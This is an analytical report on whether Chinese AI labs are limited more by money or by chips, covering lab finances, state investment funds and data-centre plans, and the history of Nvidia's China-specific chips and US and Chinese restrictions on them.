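Zhipu spent about 1.15 billion yuan on computing services for research, which was 72% of its research budget and six times its revenue. MiniMax also spent most of its research budget on renting computing for training. Much of its net loss reflects the rising value of its investors' preferred shares, which accounting rules treat as a cost. Without that and similar items, the company lost $186 million.

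Zhipu needed the listing because it was using up around 300 million yuan a month, and its cash in June 2025 would have lasted only eight or nine months. MiniMax had enough cash for several years at its rate of spending, though a lab trying to catch up with the Americans would have spent faster.

Investors were willing to supply more money. The two listings together raised over $1 billion, according to Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), and MiniMax's shares more than doubled on their first day of trading. MiniMax could therefore have sold its shares for far more.

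Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, stayed private. It raised more than $1 billion in early 2024, most of it from Alibaba, and about $300 million that summer from investors including Tencent. At the end of 2025 it raised another $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, then told his staff that Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to go public. He planned to use the new money to expand its stock of AI chips aggressively. He evidently thought Moonshot could buy more chips if it had more money, as one would expect of a lab short of money.

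Alibaba and Tencent provide much of the start-ups' private capital. Alibaba was Moonshot's largest early backer, and Tencent put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds. When such an investor has spare cash but too few chips, buying a stake in a start-up is one of the few ways it can still put the money into AI, though the start-up then competes with it for the same hardware.

### What lab leaders said in January 2026

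In the week of the two listings, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated there that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He saw a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years. According to Business Today, people at Tencent and Zhipu reportedly held similar views.

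Lin's range is wide and came from a remark in a panel discussion, not a calculation. But it is consistent with Liang's figure of 20 times, and it is roughly what one would expect from the spending gap. If American companies spend eight times as much and a Chinese buyer pays up to five times the foreign price for the best chips, the Americans get between 8 and 40 times as much new computing power. The 20% is harder to assess because Lin did not explain the estimate. It also covers only fundamental breakthroughs, so it is little help in judging whether Chinese labs can stay a few months behind.

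Lin also said that OpenAI devotes a massive amount of compute to research on its next generation of models, "whereas we are stretched thin" because meeting delivery demands consumes most of his lab's resources. The number of chips needed to serve users doesn't depend on how many a lab has, so a lab with few chips has disproportionately little left for research. Suppose an American lab has 100,000 chips and needs 40,000 to serve its users, while a Chinese lab has 10,000 and needs 7,000. The American lab has 10 times as many chips in total but 20 times as many for research (60,000 against 3,000).

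A lab could turn customers away to free chips for research. For Alibaba, this would mean giving up some of its fastest-growing business, since cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64% in July to September 2026. A start-up has even less choice, because it needs the revenue and investors want growth before they put in more money. This is one way a shortage of money can look like a shortage of chips to researchers, since a lab with a richer owner could give up the revenue and use the chips to train a larger model.

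The conflict has eased somewhat since January. Mitchell said in November that Tencent's cloud business mainly runs inference and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Serving users on Chinese chips leaves more of the Nvidia chips for training. Tencent still expects trouble with training, and Lau said its next model would take longer because of the November rule.

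### Capital as a second limit

Chan told the committee that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, lack compute because of US export controls and limited capital. He said Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. American labs can also raise money from investors who value the largest US companies in the trillions of dollars.

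His figure for Alibaba is already out of date. The company planned to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 32 billion a quarter, but from April to September 2026 it spent an average of 59 billion a quarter, almost twice as much. It did so while holding more than 470 billion yuan in reserve, so a lack of capital is unlikely to have limited the original plan.

One reply to Chan is that Chinese companies spend less because they cannot buy the chips, which would make low spending a result of the controls and not a separate limit. Tencent's 2025 accounts are good evidence for this, but the explanation only applies to a company that had money left over. The table estimates how many chips each company could have bought if Nvidia had been free to sell to it, using the foreign price and the October 2026 Chinese price of B300 chips from the DeepSeek case. For comparison, Liang's American-scale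 model would need about 50,000 chips of that generation.

| Money | Billion yuan | Chips at the foreign price | Chips at the Chinese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's and MiniMax's listings together | 7 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Moonshot's cash, end of 2025 | 10 | 21,000 | 4,200 |
| Alibaba's capex, July–September 2026 | 50.5 | 106,000 | 21,000 |
| Tencent's capex, July–September 2026 | 81.4 | 171,000 | 34,000 |

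These are upper limits, since none of the companies could spend everything on servers, and the start-ups mostly rent their computing power. The difference between the groups is still large enough to matter. At foreign prices, one quarter's capex would buy Alibaba twice the chips it needs for an American-scale model, and Tencent more than three times. At Chinese prices, buying enough chips for one such model would take over seven months of capex at Alibaba and between four and five at Tencent, if sellers could deliver that many. The reply to Chan is right about whether the two companies can train such a model, because the obstacles are supply and the resulting mark-up, but Chan is right about how many such projects they can pay for at once while also serving hundreds of millions of users, because American companies earn several times as much.

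Chan's argument better fits Zhipu and MiniMax at the time of their listings. Even without export controls, the money from both listings would have bought less than a third of the chips for one such model, and Moonshot's entire cash pile less than half. The controls raised the price of computing, but these labs would have run out of money first anyway. Since January 2025, the United States has also barred American companies from supplying Zhipu without a licence, an obstacle that more funding cannot remove.

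A start-up can move from one group to the other quickly. DeepSeek did so in 2026, when its two funding rounds raised more than 20 times what Zhipu and MiniMax raised by listing. DeepSeek had almost no revenue, which suggests that Chinese private investors will fund a start-up they believe in. It is far from certain that they would fund four or five labs like this at once.

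## State money: funds, vouchers and the two-trillion-yuan data centre plan

State investors put about 29 billion yuan into DeepSeek's two funding rounds. This is unusual, because most Chinese developers of language models rely mainly on private funding, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. The largest state funds back chipmakers and small, young companies, so the labs benefit mostly indirectly.

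| Instrument | Start | Size | Where the money comes from | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, three phases | 2014, 2019, 2024 | 138.7, 204 and 344 billion yuan | Mainly the finance ministry and China Development Bank | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | The Big Fund's third phase | AI labs, robotics, chip design |
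| National venture guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion yuan | Special treasury bonds | Young companies in many fields, through other funds |
| Local funds, such as Guangzhou's AI fund | Guangzhou: April 2026 | Guangzhou: 20 billion yuan | Local government and outside investors | Mostly local companies |
| Compute vouchers | Varies by city | 1 to 10 million yuan a year per organisation | Local governments | Organisations that rent computing power |

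### The Big Fund and the AI fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, nicknamed the Big Fund, buys shares in chip companies. Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that its early investments helped build SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, and the memory maker YMTC. The fund's three phases total 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. The third is almost as large as the $52.7 billion that the United States set aside for semiconductors in its CHIPS Act. Wang warns against reading much into that comparison, because the American programme is a fixed package of grants and tax credits, while the Big Fund owns shares and comes on top of other Chinese subsidies and tax breaks.

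The National AI Industry Investment Fund is the only national fund that invests only in AI. Cao reports in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that the industry and finance ministries set it up in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, and that a state-backed company called Guozhi manages it. The fund has a 13-year life. Almost all of its 60 billion yuan comes from the third phase of the Big Fund, so adding it to that phase's 344 billion yuan would count the same money twice.

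The AI fund has spent little of this. On 19 October 2026 an industry ministry official said that it had invested in a number of good projects, but did not name them. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists three direct investments that have become public:

- about 980 million yuan in DeepSeek
- an undisclosed sum in Moonshot
- 1.4 billion yuan in Kling AI, the video model business of the app company Kuaishou, for a stake of about 1.14%

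战投观察, a trade account that follows state investors, searched company registers and news reports and found about 16 deals by the fund, with disclosed investments totalling roughly 5.4 billion yuan. The fund's investments include the speech and language company iFlytek and several robot makers. In July it also bought into a small Beijing chip designer, 每经网 reported. The tally is unofficial and probably incomplete, but even if the true total were double, the fund would have invested less than a fifth of its money in 21 months.

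Older state funds have also favoured hardware over models. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry founded in 2017, has backed 13 AI chip companies and six model developers, according to the same account. None of the six is among the leading labs.

### How money passes from Beijing to a start-up

The 100 billion yuan venture fund is a government guidance fund, a state fund that is supposed to draw private money into sectors the state favours. It rarely picks companies itself. *从基础研究重大专项到551亿创投基金，长三角如何接力科创* (金, 2026) describes its three levels.

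The central government raises the 100 billion yuan from ultra-long special treasury bonds and gives it to a national fund company. That company invests in three regional funds, one for Beijing and its neighbours, one for the Yangtze Delta around Shanghai, and one for the Greater Bay Area in the south. Each regional fund also takes in outside money. It can buy shares in companies directly, but at least 80% of its investments must go to sub-funds, which private venture capital firms usually run. The sub-fund managers raise more money, choose the companies and buy the shares.

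Every level is meant to multiply the money from the level above. When the head of China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), announced the fund in March 2025, he said it would bring in $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. That is a fundraising target of about a trillion yuan, ten times what Beijing is putting in.

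Choosing investments takes time. The Yangtze Delta fund manages 55.1 billion yuan. By the end of October 2026, ten months after the launch, it had taken on 66 sub-funds and 12 companies as candidates. It had made final decisions on only 19 of the sub-funds and seven of the companies, for a total of 5.6 billion yuan. Some delay is normal for a new fund with ten years to invest.

Even if the fund invested at full pace, it could do little for a large lab. The average size of its sub-funds must not exceed 1 billion yuan, and at least 70% of a sub-fund's money must go to companies in their earliest stages. If a 1-billion-yuan sub-fund ignored the rules and gave all its money to one lab, the lab could buy about 420 of Nvidia's B300 chips at October's Chinese price, compared with the roughly 50,000 that Liang Wenfeng's American-scale model would need.

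### Why 20 years become three to five

The national venture fund has a life of 20 years, ten to invest and ten to sell its stakes. Officials call this "patient capital", money for companies that may not earn a profit for a decade. Wang, who spent several weeks in China interviewing investors, former employees of state companies and start-up staff, found that by the time the money has passed down to a company, its investors often want returns within three to five years.

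Local officials are one cause. They change posts every three to five years, and their promotion depends on results they can show by then, which favours opening a data centre or factory over funding research that would still be unfinished. Many local funds also require the companies they invest in to reinvest some of the money locally (返投), for instance by opening a plant, so a start-up with investors from three cities may end up with three sites it doesn't need.

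Private managers have their own deadlines, because Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones. It has also become harder to sell shares through a stock market listing. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals therefore include a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for going public. In about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable.

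Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan in a lab on the condition that, if the lab doesn't list on a stock exchange within four years, it must repay the money with simple interest of 8% a year. A lab that misses the deadline owes 132 million yuan. If it spent the investment on renting chips for a training run, it has no factory to sell, only a model that may already be out of date. Its founder therefore has good reason to choose work that will bring in revenue before the deadline.

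The courts have added to the pressure. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to use a buy-back right after a missed target triggers it, so a fund that waits longer risks losing the right. Founders who cannot pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

There are exceptions. The China Internet Investment Fund led a 600 million yuan round in the speech-recognition company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for it to list. Most of DeepSeek's investors accepted a five-year lock-up. The AI fund buys its stakes directly, without the chain of managers. But for ordinary start-ups, the problem is serious enough that in October 2026 the central Party and government offices called for longer assessment periods and better exit mechanisms for state venture funds, Eastmoney reports. It is too early to know whether local officials will change their behaviour.

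### Local funds and compute vouchers

Local governments run most guidance funds. Wang puts the committed capital of all 2,178 funds at 7.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2024. This is registered capital, much of it unpaid, and it includes 1.3 trillion yuan for infrastructure partnerships. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, says that central and local venture funds channelled $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade. The money came from taxes, land sales and state-owned partners.

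Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund money from 2000 to 2023 went to firms related to AI, but that category includes much more than labs. *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026) reports that state-owned companies in the city run nearly 200 funds, worth more than 160 billion yuan, with AI among their main investment areas, and that these funds have invested in chips, image recognition, self-driving cars and robots. The city's new 20 billion yuan AI fund is for industry-specific models. The city and its districts will provide at most 40% of the money, and the fund must aim for a return of at least 4% a year, which does not encourage long-term bets.

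SCCEI also found that government funds tend to pick firms that have produced less software than the firms private funds pick, and that these firms then grow faster. The faster growth doesn't prove that officials choose well, because a firm that starts with little software can easily double its output. Much of the money seems to go to companies that private investors had passed over, and few of those are likely to be frontier labs.

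Compute vouchers are closer to what a lab needs, because they pay for computing directly. Several cities issue them, and MERICS reports that they cover 10 to 30% of a purchase on average, up to a yearly limit of 1 million to 10 million yuan per organisation, depending on the city. Some are open to any organisation that needs computing power, whether or not it develops AI.

The limit makes vouchers almost irrelevant to a large lab. At a rate of 30%, a company reaches a limit of 10 million yuan once it spends 33 million, and it pays full price for everything after that. Zhipu spent about 1.15 billion yuan on computing services for research in the first half of 2025, so the most generous voucher would have covered less than 1% of that. For a university group or a company with 20 employees, the same voucher could pay for a substantial part of a year's experiments.

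### The two-trillion-yuan plan

Bloomberg reported on 9 June 2026 that the NDRC was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. This is the biggest number in the debate about Chinese state money. *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (The Next Web, 2026) summarises the report. The state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network, and Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the AI chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. Bloomberg's sources warned that the plan was at an early stage and that details could change.

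Beijing already planned to connect the country's data centres by 2030. The draft would bring that forward to 2028, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*.

A day later, the consultancy Trivium China objected that the plan was not very new or very large. Its *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already forecast investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years when they published guidelines for the country's data infrastructure in January 2025. That is about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies will spend about $760 billion in 2026 alone.

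Trivium is right about the sum, but the 2025 figure was a forecast of total investment from all sources. A plan that relied mostly on government bonds and reserved 80% of the technology for Chinese suppliers would be a real change in policy, even if it involved the same amount of money.

So far Beijing has not announced such a plan. On 18 June an NDRC spokesperson said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, while the government would coordinate and guide, 中国网 reported. On 31 July the NDRC said it expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In September the industry ministry's own five-year plan set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030 (an EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second).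 The plan includes clusters of 100,000 or more chips and more effort to use domestic ones, but 浙江在线's summary doesn't mention an 80% quota. Another national plan in October again promised to speed up the network, Yicai reported, without giving a sum.

The 80% share and the 2028 date therefore still rest on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The NDRC has not explained how the 2 trillion and 4 trillion figures relate. The 2 trillion may be the state-led part of the 4 trillion, or the larger forecast may have replaced it.

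The table uses annual amounts to make comparison easier. The figure for Alibaba and Tencent is twice what they spent from April to September 2026, and the American figure is the one Bloomberg used for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

| | Billion yuan a year | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Draft plan (2 trillion over five years) | 400 | 59 |
| NDRC forecast (4 trillion over five years) | 800 | 118 |
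| Alibaba's and Tencent's capital expenditure | 505 | 75 |
| Four American companies' plans for 2026 | about 4,900 | 725 |

Two private companies are already investing more than the draft plan would. They may also account for much of the NDRC's forecast, since it is mostly company investment. It would be a mistake to add the 4 trillion to private spending as if it were state money.

The telecoms companies' spending on computing is growing fast from a low base. China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026, 6.5 billion more than a year earlier, and China Telecom's spending on computing nearly doubled, according to CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). The draft plan would need 200 billion yuan in six months. If these companies are to operate most of the network, either most of their spending is still to come or somebody else will have to pay for it.

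The plan would help labs less than its size suggests, at least in the first years. With an 80% quota, most of the money for chips would go to Huawei and its Chinese competitors, which cannot yet make enough for their existing customers. China Mobile would be competing for Huawei's Ascend chips with DeepSeek, which got only 16,000 of them. Labs could rent the chips from the telecoms companies, but would not decide where the chips were installed or which customers were served first.

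### Idle data centres and scarce chips

China has built many data centres that it doesn't fully use. In 2022 the government launched a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to move heavy computing to western provinces with cheap electricity. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments and companies everywhere wanted a data centre. Wang counts more than 500 proposed projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Many of the facilities stood empty or ran at 20 to 30% capacity, and developers have since scrapped more than 100 projects.

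At the same time, Liang and Tencent's managers were complaining that they couldn't get enough chips. Data centres can have unused capacity during a chip shortage because only the right processors in large numbers are scarce. A local government can borrow money for a building with power and cooling, and order whatever chips are on sale. Wang's figure is about facilities, so part of the unused capacity may be floor space and power connections with no chips.

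The available chips are often spread across too many sites. If ten cities each have 1,000 accelerators running at 25% of capacity, they have 7,500 idle chips between them. Training a large model requires fast links between chips, so these would be much less useful to a lab than 7,500 chips in one building. The NDRC says data now takes less than 20 milliseconds to travel between the eight national computing hubs. That is fast enough for a user waiting for an answer but far too slow for training, since an H100 could do about 40 trillion operations in that time.

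The sites are also hard to combine. Regions built their own facilities with different chips and standards, which left the country with what Xinhua calls "computing islands". Software written for one make of chip may need a lot of work before it runs on another.

The national network is supposed to fix this by sending each job to a site with free capacity. At a large node in Zhengzhou, which has tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators, a manager told Xinhua that shared scheduling had raised use across the network from under 50% to full load. He works for a subsidiary of Sugon, the company that runs the site, so he was describing his own group's product, but the claim is plausible for inference and other work that fits on a few machines. Chinese demand has also grown more than a thousandfold in two years, to over 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, so the figure of 20 to 30% is probably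 out of date for many sites.

China's AI computing capacity had reached 2,185 EFLOPS by June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Yicai reports that by September a trial platform was monitoring over 60% of the country's computing capacity. Better scheduling can free chips to serve users across the country, but it cannot turn scattered older chips into a large modern cluster.

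The idle sites also suggest that money was not the labs' main constraint. Local governments had enough money to build more data centres than they could fill, while the labs complained mainly about chips.

### Is money the binding constraint?

Wang concludes that funding "is not the binding constraint" on Chinese AI, and that US limits on investment in Chinese AI companies are therefore unlikely to change much. She thinks the companies are short of customers, and that foreign governments could do more by closing their markets to them. As evidence, she points out that easily available funding has led many companies to build similar products. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, and more than 150 companies now make humanoid robots. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in two years.

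This is good evidence about the AI industry as a whole. But most of these companies make robots or apps and never train a large model, so they can be overfunded while a lab is short of money. The labs' managers also do not complain about a lack of customers. Justin Lin of Alibaba complained that serving users took up most of his lab's computing power.

Deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018, but only about 20% in 2023. In 2024 venture funds raised less than in almost any year of the previous decade, and state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money. These investors prefer young companies, local jobs and early returns, so a lab that needed billions for computing was badly placed to attract them. Zhipu was rapidly using up its cash at the time.

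By 2026 the leading labs could raise as much money as they wanted. Moonshot was worth $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $35 billion after its latest round, which raised more than $3.5 billion. 战投观察 reports that the AI fund led the round. The money raised would pay for about 50,000 B300 chips at foreign prices, enough for Liang's American-scale model, but only 10,000 at October's Chinese price.

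More state money for labs would run into the same problem. If the AI fund had put all 60 billion yuan into a single lab, the lab could have bought about 25,000 chips at that price, half of what it needed. That would help the lab a lot, but mostly at the expense of other Chinese companies. A state that wanted one lab to catch up might accept this, but Beijing has so far spread its money widely.

Unlike the other state funding, money for chip factories can increase the number of chips in the country. The Big Fund is therefore the most important of these instruments, although labs receive no money from its factory investments. It is also the slowest, because a new production line takes years and needs machines that the United States restricts. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside them, which the United States added to its export controls in December 2024. A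 chipmaker, like a lab, can therefore have plenty of cash and still be unable to buy what it needs.

The Big Fund's money has still been useful. Few private investors would have spent ten years paying for Chinese substitutes for foreign equipment, and without the state, Chinese chipmakers might well be short of money today. With that constraint removed by state funding, the factories are now limited mostly by equipment, memory and time.

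## H20 and H200: the Nvidia chips China could legally buy

Buying chips from Nvidia is much quicker than building a chip industry. The United States limited the performance of the AI chips Nvidia could sell to China but never banned them all, and Nvidia designed chips that stayed under the limits. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies legally bought over 460,000 H100e of foreign chips, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The range is fairly narrow because the sellers are listed companies that publish their sales. The table gives ChinaTalk's central figures for Nvidia's chips and the link speeds from Nvidia's specifications.

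| Chip | Sold freely until | Number bought | H100e | What Nvidia cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | Nothing |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | Links, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | Links, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | About 85% of the arithmetic |

Nvidia's rival AMD sold a similar chip, the MI308X, but Chinese buyers took only 32,500 of them, or about 22,000 H100e.

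### Designing chips to fit the rules

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached the limits for both computing speed and link speed. The link limit was 600 gigabytes a second, the same speed as the A100's links, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links without reducing computing speed.

Slow links hurt training more than inference, but engineers can partly hide the delay by having chips calculate while they wait for data. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months, setting aside part of each chip to manage the traffic. ChinaTalk calls the A800 and H800 barely downgraded and blames the rule's design for leaving them legal.

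In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed to test chips and judged them by processing power alone, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. It also limited processing power per square millimetre, so that companies could not get round the rule by combining many small chips. A chip the size of the H20 now had to score below 2,400 in total processing performance. The H20 scores 2,368 and the H100 about 15,800.

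The new rule did not limit memory. Nvidia put 96 gigabytes in the H20, with a transfer rate of 4,000 gigabytes a second, so its memory is both larger and faster than an H100's.

### What 1.5 million H20s are worth

An H20 does arithmetic at 0.15 times the speed of an H100, but its memory is 1.19 times as fast. So 1.5 million H20s equal 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and about 1.8 million by memory speed, eight times as many, and neither figure is right for every use.

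The H20 is weaker than the H100 but faster for a single user. In the earlier LLaMA example, a token takes at least 4.2 milliseconds on an H100 and 3.5 on an H20.

The H20's advantage shrinks as more users share the chip. For each parameter it fetches, a chip does two operations per user. At 16-bit precision, an H20 can do about 74 operations in the time it takes to fetch one parameter, enough for 37 users. An H100 can do about 590, enough for 295. A provider that can group hundreds of users together therefore gets far more out of an H100. Long conversations help the H20, because the chip must also fetch stored data about each user's earlier tokens. Reading prompts favours the H100, because it is mostly arithmetic. A 4,000-token prompt takes at least 0.06 seconds on an H100 and 0.38 on an H20.

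So the H20 is a good chip for writing long answers and a poor one for training.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia (2025), the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that one group had argued that Chinese companies were already breaking the rules on supercomputers, and that DeepSeek's machine for training V3 probably broke them too. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, so Nvidia could not avoid it by selling a similar chip.

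Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in H20 stock and orders, but wrote off $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban. Nvidia (2025) told investors that it could not ship another $2.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. The H20 reportedly sold for $12,000 to $15,000, so the combined $10.5 billion would have bought 700,000 to 875,000 chips. The ban kept Chinese companies from buying roughly half as many H20s as they had bought in total, though some of them turned to smuggled chips.

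The US government reversed its policy in July 2025, when Nvidia said it had been assured of licences. In August the Trump administration asked for 15% of the revenue in return. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, called the 15% an "expectation" that the government had not put into a regulation. She thought sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded.

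The sales came to about $60 million, according to a copy of Nvidia's February 2026 annual report. That is 4,000 to 5,000 chips. Kress told investors in November 2025 that large orders "never materialized", blaming geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025)).

### Why Beijing told companies not to buy

By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden functions that would let outsiders track the chips or switch them off. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking built into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

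In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer chip that Nvidia had made for China. Chinese antitrust officials were also investigating Nvidia. In their preliminary findings, they objected to Nvidia complying with US export controls by selling degraded products in China, according to Game Industry Library (2026). But US law forbade Nvidia to sell the full versions.

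Beijing's reasons concerned both security and industry. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Chinese government had spent a decade and hundreds of billions of yuan on domestic chips, so it was unlikely to welcome that dependence.

The later decisions suggest that protecting Chinese chipmakers mattered more than fear of backdoors. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A government that feared backdoors would be unlikely to let its best labs train their most valuable models on the suspect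 chips. The policy does make sense as protection, because Chinese chips can already handle much of the inference, the H20's main use, while AsiaOne says none yet matches the H200 for training.

### The terms for the H200

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee. The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20. It belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, while the newer Blackwell chips stayed banned.

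The conditions came in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To have its application considered on the merits, a seller must certify, among other things, that

- its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States
- the exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users
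- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in third countries, so Alibaba might get a licence to install H200s in Hangzhou but would probably be refused one for Singapore.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the fee as a 25% import tariff by having the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Officials can also inspect them there. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has introduced optional software that estimates a chip's location, which is useful against smuggling but close to what the Chinese regulator had complained about.

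In March 2026 US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, including AMD's chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). The Edge Singapore's longer version of the story adds that total shipments could still reach a million. By May Washington had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. The Financial Times later reported that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, so either officials raised the limit or one of the reports is wrong.

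### How many H200s arrived

For months Nvidia sold no H200s to China. By January David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). In late February an export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In March, according to PC Gamer, Beijing reportedly approved some imports and Nvidia restarted production, which it had stopped because US and Chinese restrictions had in effect closed the Chinese market. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still called the quantity shipped "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

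The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every purchase needs approval from the NDRC, China's planning agency. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips. With servers and cooling, 600,000 H200s would draw roughly 800 megawatts, the output of a large power station.

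Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This is the only official sales figure. She did not say how many chips that was, but at $25,000 to $40,000 each, a reasonable range for an H200 at the official price, it would be 60,000 to 96,000.

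| | H200s |
|---|---|
| Reported US ceiling on all sales | 1,000,000 |
| Ten approved buyers at 75,000 each | 750,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Reported ceiling on Beijing's approvals | under 200,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's sales figure | 60,000–96,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | 20,000 |

Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November, a source told Reuters. If "several" means three to six, 30,000 to 60,000 chips had reached the mainland with both governments' permission. The sales figure is higher, perhaps because it includes servers and networking equipment, or chips that customers have bought but keep in Hong Kong. Even 96,000 H200s would add only about a fifth to the 460,000 H100e that Chinese companies had already bought legally.

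Kress also said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these products to China, without explaining why or for how long. Her forecast for the next quarter included no such sales, but that alone means little, because Nvidia had also left China out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion there. The halt came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive and a day after Washington issued its rule on remote access. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) treats the halt as a sign of a tougher line on China since Huang left. Nvidia may also have seen no point in sending more chips to a full warehouse.

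The halt does not end all legal sales. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, graphics cards weak enough to export. At the list price of about $12,000 each, the order is worth over $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter. It is unclear how many of the cards Nvidia will deliver, or whether Beijing will let them in.

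### Who set the limit

Until the summer of 2025, only the US government limited which Nvidia chips Chinese companies could legally buy, and they bought the permitted chips in large numbers. Since then, the Chinese government has usually restricted those chips more tightly than the US government has. In the autumn of 2026, the United States had approved enough buyers for at least 750,000 H200s, but China was letting in a small fraction of that number.

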